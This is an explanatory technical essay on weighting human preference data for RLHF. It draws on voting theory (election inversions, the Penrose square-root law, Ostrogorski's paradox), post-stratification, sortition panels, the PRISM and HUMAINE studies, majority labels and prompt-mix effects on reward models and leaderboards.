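| Number of groups | Each group's support is random | Every person flips a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.3% | 18.1% |
| Large odd number | 16.7% | 20.5% |

May proved the limit of 16.7 percent, or 1/6, in 1948, as *The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion* (de Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) describes. For five groups, *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis* (Wilson and Pritchard, 2007) gives 15.9 percent, but the inequalities it lists allow an option to get more votes in a group than the group has members. Capping the votes at the group's size gives 55/384, or 14.3 percent, as Feix and colleagues found.

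These models describe evenly balanced disputes between independent groups. De Mouzon and colleagues report that if the same random level of support applies to everyone, the probability of an inversion approaches zero as the groups grow. A clear overall lead also makes inversions less likely, but mainly when there are many groups. Feix and colleagues consider a case where average support is 52 percent and each group's support is equally likely to be anywhere from 42 to 62 percent. Inversions then occur about 7 percent of the time with 51 groups, but their formula gives 13 percent with three groups, slightly more than in an even contest. A small lead would therefore do little to prevent inversions if a developer took majority labels from three or four age bands.

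The British scientist Lionel Penrose studied a different problem, how much power undivided votes give each citizen. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, explain the reasoning with the Council of the European Union, where each minister casts their country's whole vote. In their example, Italians favour a proposal by 30 million to 29 million, all 43 million Spaniards oppose it, and most people in Malta favour it. If ministers have weights proportional to population and follow their national majorities, the proposal passes, although far more people oppose it than support it. This happens because Italy's vote counts for all 59 million Italians, though almost half of them oppose the proposal.

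Penrose asked how likely one citizen is to decide their country's vote. That happens only if everyone else is evenly split. If $N$ people vote independently and are equally likely to choose either side, the probability is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$. It is about 8 percent in a group of 100 and 0.8 percent in a group of 10,000, so making the group 100 times larger reduces each member's chance only tenfold. If each country's voting power were proportional to its population, citizens of large countries would therefore have more influence than citizens of small ones. Penrose's square-root law removes this difference by making each country's power proportional to $\sqrt N$.

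The law assumes that people within a group vote independently. If everyone in a country always agreed, each citizen's influence on its vote would be proportional to $1/N$, and power proportional to population would be fair. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption against US and European elections and rejected it. Large electorates produce close results much less often than coin flips would, because people respond to the same events and campaigns. The chance of casting a decisive vote was roughly proportional to $1/N$. They conclude that giving jurisdictions votes in proportion to population is basically fair, and that giving each jurisdiction equal votes, as in the US Senate, underrepresents people in large ones.

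*Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations* shows for three states that square-root weights don't always minimise inversions, even when votes are independent. In *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, Kirsch and Toth (2021) instead look for the weights that bring the margin in a council as close as possible, on average, to the margin in a vote of the whole population. If influences such as religion or tradition move people within each group together, but groups are independent of one another, the best weights are proportional to population. If opinions are also correlated across groups, the best weights are a constant plus a part proportional to population. The constant makes sense because a small group's vote also carries information about what people in other groups want.

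The US Electoral College has this form, since each state gets two votes plus a number roughly proportional to its population. Feix and colleagues calculate that without those two extra votes per state, Al Gore, who won the popular vote in 2000, would also have won the Electoral College, by 225 to 211.

In *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021), Kirsch and Toth also study voters who influence one another directly. When that influence is weak and equally strong between all voters, each group's best weight is a constant plus a term proportional to the square root of its size. When the influence is strong and positive between all groups, any weights work equally well, because the groups almost always vote the same way.

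All of these results correct for the information lost when a divided group casts a single vote. A developer who keeps every comparison and averages them preserves that information. Weights proportional to group size then reproduce the raters' overall split exactly, so neither the square-root law nor the constant gives a reason to favour small groups in preference data.

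## Weighting raters to match a population

Post-stratification gives each group of raters a share of the total weight equal to the group's share of the target population. Unlike equal weight per group, it uses groups only to correct a skewed sample. Each person in the target population counts equally, so a small group gains weight only if it is underrepresented among the raters.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, give each rater in group $g$ the weight $P_g/S_g$, where $P_g$ is the group's share of the population and $S_g$ is its share of the raters. If the developer also divides by the rater's number of comparisons, $N_i$, the loss becomes

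$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{population}} = \sum_n \frac{P_g}{S_g\,N_i}\,\ell_n.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the loss for equal weight per group with $P_g$ in place of $1/G$.

Suppose people over 55 make up 10 of 100 raters but 30 percent of the population. Each older rater then gets a weight of 0.30/0.10, or 3, and each younger rater gets 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. Nine of the ten older raters and 40 of the 90 younger raters prefer a cautious response to a direct one.

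| Weighting | Cautious response's share | Weight of an older rater relative to a younger one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per rater | 49% | 1 |
| Matched to the population | 58% | 3.9 |
| Equal per group | 67% | 9 |

The cautious response loses narrowly if raters count equally and wins after post-stratification. It also wins if groups count equally, but the margin would be right only if half the population were over 55.

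Post-stratification is also harder to manipulate by redrawing the groups. If a developer splits the older group into three age bands, the bands' population shares still add up to 30 percent.

### When the correction helps

Weighting can correct for the number of older raters, but not for which older people became raters. Suppose only 60 percent of older people in the population prefer the cautious response, and those who do paid tasks online are unusually cautious. If the younger raters are typical of younger people, true support for the cautious response is 49.1 percent. The unweighted figure of 49 percent is then nearly correct by luck, and post-stratification moves the estimate 9 points away from the truth.

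Weighting also reduces precision. In this example, the weighted result is as precise as one from 69 equally weighted raters. If each rater has a firm preference and each group is about evenly divided, the standard error rises from 5.0 to 6.0 percentage points. But weighting also removes an error equal to 0.2 times the difference in support between the age groups. With 100 raters, weighting reduces the expected squared error only if the groups differ by more than about 17 points. With 1,000 raters, a difference of about 5 points is enough.

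Eckman and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. In the simulated population, half the people were more likely than the other half to find a tweet offensive. A balanced training set had six labels per tweet from each half. An unbalanced set had six from the less sensitive half and three from the more sensitive half, and the corrected set duplicated those three.

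Classifiers trained on the unbalanced labels misjudged what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the two halves moved further apart. Duplicating the scarce labels brought the error close to that of classifiers trained on the balanced set. Duplication made little difference to accuracy on yes-or-no labels, which depend only on which side of the threshold a prediction falls. A reward model's scores depend on the predicted share itself, so the result for shares is probably more relevant to RLHF. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, duplication didn't help overall.

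Eckman and colleagues built their two halves so that only group membership affected the labels, which is the best possible case for weighting. They point out that weighting real raters reduces bias only if the attributes used are related to the judgments. Weighting also requires raters to report their attributes truthfully, and some don't.

### Do different groups prefer different models?

PRISM, the dataset whose raters scored several responses at a time, was an early attempt to collect preferences along with detailed information about the people who held them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about their values or controversial topics. The samples for the United States and Britain had 300 people each and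 were matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. No such samples were available elsewhere, so the researchers ran 33 smaller national studies and balanced them by gender where they could.

The models' ranking varied with where participants lived. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. But the dataset has only 60 participants in its Asian category and 118 in its African one. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the order of the top ten models changed a lot from draw to draw. Some of the regional shifts could therefore be due to chance.

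A much larger study has less of this problem. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, an evaluation by the recruitment firm Prolific in which 23,404 people in the US and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models and picked the better one or declared a tie.

Prolific recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each. Small groups were therefore heavily over-represented, which makes the estimates for them more precise. Census weighting then removes the extra influence. The statistical model gives each language model a general skill $\theta$ and an adjustment $u_g$ for each demographic group, and calculates its score in the population as

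$$\theta^{\text{pop}} = \theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_{g \in \text{age}} P_g u_g + \sum_{g \in \text{ethnicity}} P_g u_g + \sum_{g \in \text{politics}} P_g u_g\right).$$

A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and second and tenth among Britons in the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best model for the weighted population.

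These figures are good evidence that age matters for which model people prefer, at least in two countries and in short text conversations. They measure how much age groups disagree, not how much census weighting changed the final ranking. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in scores could move a model several places. The formula also adds the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't represent a preference that only older Black Democrats share, for instance. Petrova and colleagues didn't stratify by gender, education or income, which may matter too.

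Both studies compared finished models, which differ in many ways. Differences between versions of one assistant trained with different weights may be smaller. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the original participants two years later. They trained one model on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences and another that also learned each participant's own preferences. In blind tests, participants preferred both to the untuned model, but tuning to the individual added only a little. Reweighting whole groups would therefore probably change people's satisfaction even less. However, each participant had supplied only a few dozen comparisons, and a better method might learn more from them.

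### Letting one group choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also used the original PRISM data to study how much it matters who gives the feedback. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole US sample, or of 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. For each group, they found the existing model it rated highest on average and calculated how highly other participants rated that model. Ideally, they would have trained a separate model on each group's preferences.

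Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the US sample as a whole rated poorly. Groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the whole sample than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants made better choices for the whole sample than representative groups of the same size, but worse choices for non-white participants.

It seems odd that an unrepresentative group could make a better choice for everyone on average. Some invented numbers show how it might happen. Suppose 70 percent of people are white, and two models get these average ratings:

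| Model | White participants | Non-white participants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 67.0 |
| B | 66 | 64 | 65.4 |

Model A has the higher overall average, but its lead is only 1.6 points, so a representative group of 100 will sometimes pick B by chance. Among white participants the lead is 4 points, so an all-white group picks A more reliably. Picking A more often raises the overall average but lowers the average for non-white participants.

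Post-stratification estimates the same overall average, so it would also favour model A. It gives a minority weight in proportion to its share of the population, but the majority can still outvote the minority.

The US sample had only about 300 people, and the researchers warn that samples this small may be unrepresentative in ways they didn't measure. Groups also talked to the models about different things, so if an all-white group picked a different model, the experiment can't separate the effect of its members' tastes from the effect of the questions they asked. The results were similar in the British sample and when the researchers counted how often people chose a model instead of averaging their ratings.

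Even the best choice for the US sample left many people dissatisfied. When participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, they chose it only 45 percent of the time.

### Panels drawn by lottery

Sana and colleagues designed their per-rater weighting as part of a larger method based on sortition, the random selection of people for a citizens' assembly, subject to quotas that make the assembly resemble the public. They applied sortition to the PRISM raters who had supplied usable comparisons, with quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age based on US adults. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

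Many different panels can meet the quotas. The algorithm chooses a lottery over them that makes the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Each rater $i$ then has a probability $\pi_i$ of being on the panel. A developer can draw one panel and train only on its members' comparisons (the "hard panel"), or keep all raters and give rater $i$'s comparisons the weight $\pi_i/N_i$ (the "soft panel").

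The probabilities work much like post-stratification weights. Every possible panel meets the quotas, so the weighted pool of raters meets them too. This avoids filling every combination of seven attributes, but it matches each attribute separately, so a panel can have the right number of women and of people over 55 and still have almost no women over 55.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization on four versions of the data.

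| Version | Raters | Comparisons | Weight on each comparison | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | Equal | 2 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | $\pi_i/N_i$ | 2 |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | $1/N_i$ | About 20 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | Equal | About 12 |

They tested the models with 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times per question. The hard-panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM in 61.8 percent of these judgments, and the soft-panel model beat it in 52.0 percent. The order of the models was the same with two smaller versions of Llama.

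The experiment can't isolate the benefit of equal weight per person. The soft panel differs from the baseline both in dividing by $N_i$ and in applying the selection probabilities, and no version divides by $N_i$ alone. The two-point gain could come from either change, or one could have helped while the other did harm. The confidence interval, from 50.6 to 53.4 percent, reflects uncertainty about the questions but not variation between training runs.

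The larger gain for the hard panel is even harder to attribute to representation. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's loss equals the hard panel's loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. Both methods aim at the same population, so something else must explain the gap of almost ten points between their results. The 145 people drawn may have happened to suit the test. The model also trained on each of their comparisons about ten times as often as the baseline model did on each of its own. The model trained on the US sample, which was also small and heavily repeated, came second. Sana and colleagues retrained both models for fewer steps, so that their parameters changed about as much as the baseline's, and the order stayed the same. But the hard-panel model still made about 12 passes through its data. A panel of 145 raters drawn without quotas would have been a useful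 control.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the US, and 27 were in Britain. A married Christian of the right age from another country could fill an American quota, although nationality may matter more than marital status for some preferences. The judge was a language model. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well with one another, but that doesn't show Americans would have ranked them the same way. A better test would add the missing versions, draw several panels and have people from the target population compare the results.

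### Which population?

Post-stratification needs a target population, and the choice of population can matter more than the correction. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim to represent people's preferences is incomplete unless it specifies whose preferences count. A developer might choose the assistant's users, the citizens of one country or everyone the assistant's answers affect.

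Suppose 65 percent of people under 35 prefer the direct response, as do 50 percent of those aged 35 to 55 and 30 percent of those over 55. The table applies these figures to populations with different age mixes. As in the ten-rater example, the last column assumes a single shared score gap and reinforcement learning with $\beta = 5$.

| Population | Under 35 / 35 to 55 / over 55 | Support for the direct response | Chance of a direct response after training |
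|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, unweighted | 50 / 40 / 10 | 55.5% | 75% |
| Users | 60 / 30 / 10 | 57.0% | 80% |
| Adult citizens | 30 / 35 / 35 | 47.5% | 38% |
| Patients affected by medical answers | 10 / 20 / 70 | 37.5% | 7% |

Weighting the raters to match the users changes support by only 1.5 points, but choosing citizens instead of users changes it by 9.5 points and reverses the result. Reinforcement learning magnifies small majorities, so when opinion is closely divided, even two reasonable definitions of "users" could produce different assistants. For example, one definition might include people who opened the assistant only once, while the other excludes them.

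A weight that looks like a technical correction can change what a result estimates. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses survey data with equal numbers of people from each of several European countries. It omits a standard weight for population size because the weight would make the result an estimate for Europe as a whole. Neither the weighted nor the unweighted result is more accurate in general, since they estimate different things.

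If the target is the assistant's users, the right weights may also vary by prompt. Wu and Bodhwani write the population's preference for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g(x)\,P(y \mid x, g),$$

where $w_g(x)$ is group $g$'s share of the population for that prompt. If people over 55 are a tenth of all users but half of those who ask about pensions, their share of the weight should be 50 percent on pension prompts and much less on most others. If the target is all citizens, their share is the same on every prompt.

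Developers may choose whichever population is easiest to measure. Petrova and colleagues limited HUMAINE to the US and Britain partly because census data were available for weighting. There is no census of an assistant's users, so a developer would have to survey them or ask for personal details that many would rather not give. The people affected by an assistant are even harder to count. Weighting also can't represent groups that have no raters. For example, PRISM's participants all speak English, so no weights could make them represent people who don't.

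The population also changes over time. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, trains small reward models to imitate individual raters and has a "jury" of them vote on an assistant's answers. In a demonstration with simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, changing the jury's makeup could substantially change which answer won. Freedman writes that a jury should represent the people a decision affects, but that researchers haven't settled how to do this. The method adds new jurors over time, and a developer using post-stratification would likewise need to update the population shares and the comparisons.

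### People with the same attributes

Demographic attributes often predict an individual's opinions poorly. In the European survey data, the attributes in people's profiles explained only about 19 percent of the variation in their answers. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individual raters would judge pieces of text. For raters outside the training data, adding their demographic attributes barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

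Demographic weighting can still be useful when group membership predicts individual preferences poorly. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and 40 percent of one and 60 percent of the other prefer the direct response. Group membership then explains only 4 percent of the variation between individuals. But if 90 percent of the raters come from the first group, the unweighted result is 42 percent, when true support is 50 percent. Weighting the groups equally corrects this 8-point error.

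The weak predictions matter more for biases that weighting can't correct. People who sign up to rate AI responses may be more curious about technology, more patient or more trusting than others of the same age, gender and education. Post-stratification treats them as typical of their group. When most of the variation in preferences is within groups, this bias can be large, and matching seven attributes instead of three doesn't necessarily reduce it. A developer could weight on attitudes more closely related to the judgments, such as trust in AI, if a good survey measured them in the target population.

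A developer who tested demographic weighting on language models standing in for raters would probably overestimate how well it works. The same attributes that explained 19 percent of the variation in real people's answers explained 70 percent for Gemini and 73 percent for GPT-5-mini when these models answered in the role of survey respondents.

An accurate average can also hide errors in each group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other support an option. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall average of 50 percent right. An assistant that adapts its answers to a user's apparent age or background could make this mistake, and a test of its average behaviour wouldn't detect it.

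The effect of weighting also depends on which responses raters could choose between. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that PRISM used a diverse set of people and models to get diverse preferences and responses, but that Zhang and colleagues found the responses culturally very similar. If both responses in a pair reflect the same values, raters with different values can't express them through their choice. Giving those raters more weight then only amplifies their preferences about length or tone.

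Raters in PRISM and HUMAINE also chose what to talk about. In PRISM, older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones, and women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men. Giving older raters more weight therefore gives travel questions more weight, and this change in the mix of topics may affect how a reward model that shares parameters across prompts scores responses in general.

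## Equal weight per prompt

A developer can also set the balance between topics directly by giving every prompt the same total weight, no matter who judged it or how many comparisons it has.

### Averaging within a ranking

InstructGPT (2022) is the best-known example. OpenAI divided each ranking's total penalty by its number of comparisons, which is $K(K-1)/2$ for $K$ responses, so that a ranking of nine responses wouldn't count six times as much as a ranking of four.

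The reason was overfitting, not fairness between prompts. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the comparisons from one ranking are highly correlated, and when the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight comparisons, so the model could train on the same text eight times during that pass. Putting the whole ranking into one update stopped the overfitting, and the model then predicted unseen comparisons much better. It also saved computation, because the model read each response only once.

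A developer could put all 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses into one update and add up their penalties instead of averaging them. The gain from grouping therefore isn't evidence that prompts should have equal weight.

Current guidance is similar. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert describes averaging all the comparisons on a prompt within one batch, and gives a second reason for it, which is to stop prompts with many responses from dominating the loss. He also writes that no variant of the reward model's loss has become the single best practice.

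One variant he describes scores the whole ranking at once instead of splitting it into pairs. If all K responses start with equal scores, the penalty is $\log K!$, which is 3.2 for a ranking of four and 12.8 for a ranking of nine. The longer ranking therefore counts about four times as much, compared with six times under a plain sum over pairs and equal weight under OpenAI's average. A ratio of four is reasonable if the aim is to weight rankings by how much information they contain, since a ranking of nine picks one of 362,880 possible orders and a ranking of four picks one of 24.

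OpenAI's formula gives equal weight to each ranking, which isn't always the same as equal weight per prompt. If three raters rank responses to one prompt and a single rater ranks responses to another, the first prompt has three times the weight. To make prompts count equally, the developer has to divide again by the number of rankings for each prompt.

### When the weights between prompts have no effect

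Whether any of this changes the reward model's scores depends on how flexible the model is. Write $L_x$ for the total penalty from the comparisons on prompt $x$, $r_x$ for the scores of the responses to that prompt, and $v_x$ for the prompt's weight, which is positive. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_x v_x\,L_x(r_x).$$

Suppose the reward model can fit the scores for each prompt independently. Each term in the sum then depends on different scores, so minimising each term separately minimises the whole sum. Multiplying $L_x$ by a positive number doesn't change which scores minimise it. The best scores are therefore the same for any positive weights, including equal ones.

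The weights matter when prompts share parameters. If one set of parameters $\theta$ determines all the scores, the minimum is where

$$\sum_x v_x\,\nabla L_x(\theta) = 0.$$

Each prompt pulls the parameters towards the values that suit it best, and $v_x$ sets the strength of the pull.

Suppose equal numbers of raters compare a direct and a cautious response to each of three prompts. Thirty percent prefer the direct response for a question about a drug dosage, 80 percent for a question about anatomy, and 70 percent for a recipe. The table shows the share of raters that the reward model predicts will prefer the direct response for each prompt, first with equal weights and then with triple weight on the dosage question.

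| What the reward model can tell apart | Equal weights: dosage / anatomy / recipe | Triple weight on dosage |
|---|---|---|
| All three prompts | 30 / 80 / 70 | 30 / 80 / 70 |
| Medical questions from recipes | 55 / 55 / 70 | 42.5 / 42.5 / 70 |
| Nothing | 60 / 60 / 60 | 48 / 48 / 48 |

In the middle row, only the relative weights of the two medical questions matter, because the model has to treat those questions alike. The weights of the medical questions don't change the recipe's score.

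If a prompt wasn't in the training data, its scores depend entirely on what the model learned from other prompts. With equal weights, the model in the middle row predicts that 55 percent of people would prefer a direct answer to a new medical question, compared with 42.5 percent with the other weights. Most requests to a public assistant are new, so choosing weights between prompts is mainly a decision about how to generalise.

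The proof also assumes that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. Developers usually stop earlier to avoid overfitting, and the scores for a heavily weighted prompt change faster during training. So the weights can have some effect even on a very flexible model.

Unlike weights between prompts, weights between raters on the same prompt change $L_x$ itself, so they affect even a model that scores every prompt separately. However flexible the model is, it can't match two raters who disagree about the same pair of responses.

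Reinforcement learning introduces another set of prompt weights. Lambert explains that this stage estimates the assistant's performance by averaging the reward over a sample of prompts, so a type of request that appears twice as often counts twice as much. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, some of them written by its raters, and about 31,000 for reinforcement learning, all from customers. A developer who gives prompts equal weight when training the reward model can therefore partly undo this by sampling prompts for reinforcement learning from ordinary traffic.

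### Majority labels

When several raters judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice, which *Diverging Preferences* describes as standard practice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that a reward model trained on these labels follows the Copeland rule. It ranks the responses to a prompt by $w_i$, the number of other responses that response $i$ beats by majority vote. At the minimum of the loss, the scores satisfy

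$$\sum_{k \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_k) = w_i.$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response $i$. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores must match the order of the counts. Under the ordinary loss, the right side is the sum of the response's actual win rates, which gives the Borda count instead.

Unlike the Borda count, the Copeland rule always ranks a response first if it beats every other one head-to-head. But the theorem guarantees only the order of the scores, not their size. If one of three responses wins both its contests, its predicted wins must add up to 2, and each $\sigma$ is below 1, so no finite lead can satisfy the equation. The response's lead therefore keeps growing, however narrow its majorities, until training stops or another constraint limits it.

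*Diverging Preferences* includes evidence of this overconfidence. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair, using either majority labels or every individual label. On held-out pairs that most raters had called a tie, the model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response a 66 percent chance of winning on average, compared with 58 percent for the model trained on all labels. On pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the figures were 79 and 67 percent. Using all the labels only partly solved the problem, since both kinds of model still favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

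In 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, which in effect gave them a weight of zero.

Xiao and colleagues point out that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 1, so the Borda count and the Copeland rule coincide, and ordinary training ranks a response first if it wins all its recorded comparisons. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well despite the known failures of the Borda count.

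The explanation seems weaker than it sounds, because each of these majorities is a single rater's label. In the earlier example of the panicking presenter, 55 of 100 raters preferred the blunt response to both alternatives, and everyone preferred the short-but-kind response to the warm one. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater judges each of the three pairs. The blunt response wins both its comparisons only 30 percent of the time ($0.55 \times 0.55$), while the short-but-kind response wins both of its comparisons 45 percent of the time. In the remaining 25 percent, the labels form a cycle in which each response beats one other, so all three get the same score. The theorem guarantees that training respects the recorded labels, which may not match what most people prefer.

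The theorem is also about a single prompt whose responses the model can score freely. If thousands of similar prompts have one label each and share parameters, the model learns the average of those labels, so it again treats a 55 percent majority as 55 percent. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of ordinary RLHF largely incidental, and recommend majority labels if developers start to collect several judgments per pair. That recommendation suits a developer who wants the majority's favourite to win on each prompt, but not one who wants the scores to reflect how divided people are.

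### A majority on every prompt but not among raters

Majority labels can also produce an assistant that most raters disagree with on most prompts. Suppose five raters choose between a direct response (D) and a cautious one (C) on three prompts.

| Rater | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Choice on most prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | C | C |
| 2 | C | D | C | C |
| 3 | C | C | D | C |
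| 4 | D | D | D | D |
| 5 | D | D | D | D |
| Majority | D | D | D | C |

Directness wins each prompt by three votes to two, yet three of the five raters prefer caution on most prompts. This is Ostrogorski's paradox, named after the political scientist Moisey Ostrogorsky. In its original form, a party can win an election because most voters agree with it on most issues, even though a majority disagrees with it on every issue.

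The paradox arises when the developer replaces individual votes with majority verdicts, not from unequal numbers of comparisons. Every rater judges every prompt once, and directness wins 9 of the 15 comparisons, so its average share is 60 percent whether comparisons, raters or prompts count equally. But directness wins the majority vote on all three prompts, while only two of the five raters prefer it on most prompts.

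With a single shared score gap, equal prior chances and reinforcement learning at $\beta = 5$, the assistant responds directly 88 percent of the time under the plain average and 12 percent of the time under one verdict per rater. With one verdict per prompt, no label favours caution, so the gap grows without limit and the assistant almost always responds directly.

Neither set of verdicts is obviously right. If the assistant can treat each prompt separately, a majority prefers directness on each one. If it must have one general style, and raters care about the three prompts equally, most of them would rather have a cautious assistant. One compromise is an assistant that is cautious on prompt 1 and direct on the other two. It gives raters 2 to 5 what they want on two of the three prompts, but it does nothing rater 1 wants and satisfies 8 of the 15 preferences, compared with 9 for directness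 on every prompt.

If every rater judges every prompt and one response style wins at least 75 percent of the comparisons, most raters can't be on the losing side most of the time, so the paradox can't occur. If a fraction $f$ of raters prefer caution on most prompts, each of them chooses directness less than half the time. Even if everyone else always chooses directness, it wins less than $f/2 + (1-f)$, or $1 - f/2$, of the comparisons. When $f$ is more than half, that is less than 75 percent.

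### What counts as one prompt

Equal weight per prompt requires a rule for deciding when two requests are the same, and this rule can determine the result. In the original ten-rater example, directness had 40 percent support on ten prompts and 100 percent on prompt 11, an average of 45.5 percent across prompts. If the raters had seen prompt 11 in $k$ different wordings and each counted as a separate prompt, the average support for directness would be $(4+k)/(10+k)$. Two wordings produce a tie, and three give directness 54 percent.

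Merging prompts can have the same effect. If prompts 1 to 10 are all about cooking, prompt 11 is about software, and the developer gives each topic equal weight, directness gets the average of 40 and 100 percent, which is 70 percent.

OpenAI removed near-duplicates from its InstructGPT data by looking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text. This takes little compute, but it compares wording rather than meaning, so "Write a story about a wise frog" and "I'd like a story about a wise frog" count as two prompts. It can also treat two requests as duplicates when they share a long set of instructions and differ only in the document at the end.

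Conversations cause a similar problem. The prompt for the fourth reply includes everything before it, so a four-turn conversation can count as four prompts or as one. If turns count equally, people who have long conversations get more influence. If conversations count equally, a user who asks about four unrelated things in one conversation gets a quarter as much weight on each as someone who asks about them in separate conversations.

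Languages are harder still, because a translated prompt makes the same request but people may expect a different degree of directness in Japanese than in Dutch. In early data from LMArena, the public site where people compare anonymous models, 77 percent of conversations were in English and the rest were in more than 100 other languages. Giving each language equal weight would reduce English to less than 1 percent of the total weight.

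Developers can avoid sharp boundaries by dividing each prompt's weight by the number of similar prompts in the data, including itself. Fifty rewordings of a question then count about as much as one. The developer still has to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as similar and, as with demographic groups, it is safer to decide before seeing which response each choice favours.

### Who chooses the prompts

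Somebody also has to choose which prompts raters see. A topic that never appears has no weight under any formula.

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's Playground website. About 46 percent asked the model to generate text, 12 percent were open questions and 11 percent asked for ideas. More than 96 percent of the data was in English. Raters skipped requests they found very unclear, which removed some of the prompts where users might disagree most about what a good answer is.

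Equal weight per prompt gives more influence to people who write more prompts, just as equal weight per comparison gives more influence to raters who make more comparisons. OpenAI limited this effect by taking at most 200 prompts from each customer account, so no account could supply more than about 0.6 percent of the reward model's 33,000 prompts. But a customer at the limit still had 200 times as much influence on the mix as someone who sent one prompt.

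The mix of training prompts can make a large difference to how often raters prefer a model. OpenAI also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with many classification and question-answering exercises. Such tasks made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests. Raters compared each version, on customers' prompts, with a model trained on example answers to such prompts. They preferred the FLAN version about 30 percent of the time and the T0 version 27 percent. The example answers also differed, so the mix of prompts probably explains only part of the gap.

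### Evidence from public leaderboards

More evidence about prompt mixes comes from leaderboards, which rank finished models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Reward models use the same mathematics, but Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that a leaderboard scores a model across prompts, whereas a reward model scores an answer given its prompt. A standard leaderboard is therefore like the bottom row of the earlier table, where nothing distinguishes one prompt from another and the mix has its full effect. The effect on a reward model is probably smaller, but leaderboard results don't measure it.

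Users of LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, can type any prompt they like. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, used an algorithm to sort the prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which had about 1 percent of the total. They drew 30 prompts from each of several topics and had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the time on Python game programming but only 53 percent on film recommendations.

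The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so the leaderboard's formula weights each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of being shown. This gives all pairs of models equal weight but doesn't adjust the mix of prompts that users submit. Chiang and colleagues expected that mix to be skewed because the users were mostly hobbyists and researchers.

Weighting topics equally wouldn't always change much. Across the eight topics that Chiang and colleagues list, GPT-4's average win rate is 70 percent if topics are weighted equally and 67 percent if they are weighted by size. These topics cover only about 3 percent of the prompts, but they show that large differences between topics can nearly cancel out if popular topics aren't systematically better for one model.

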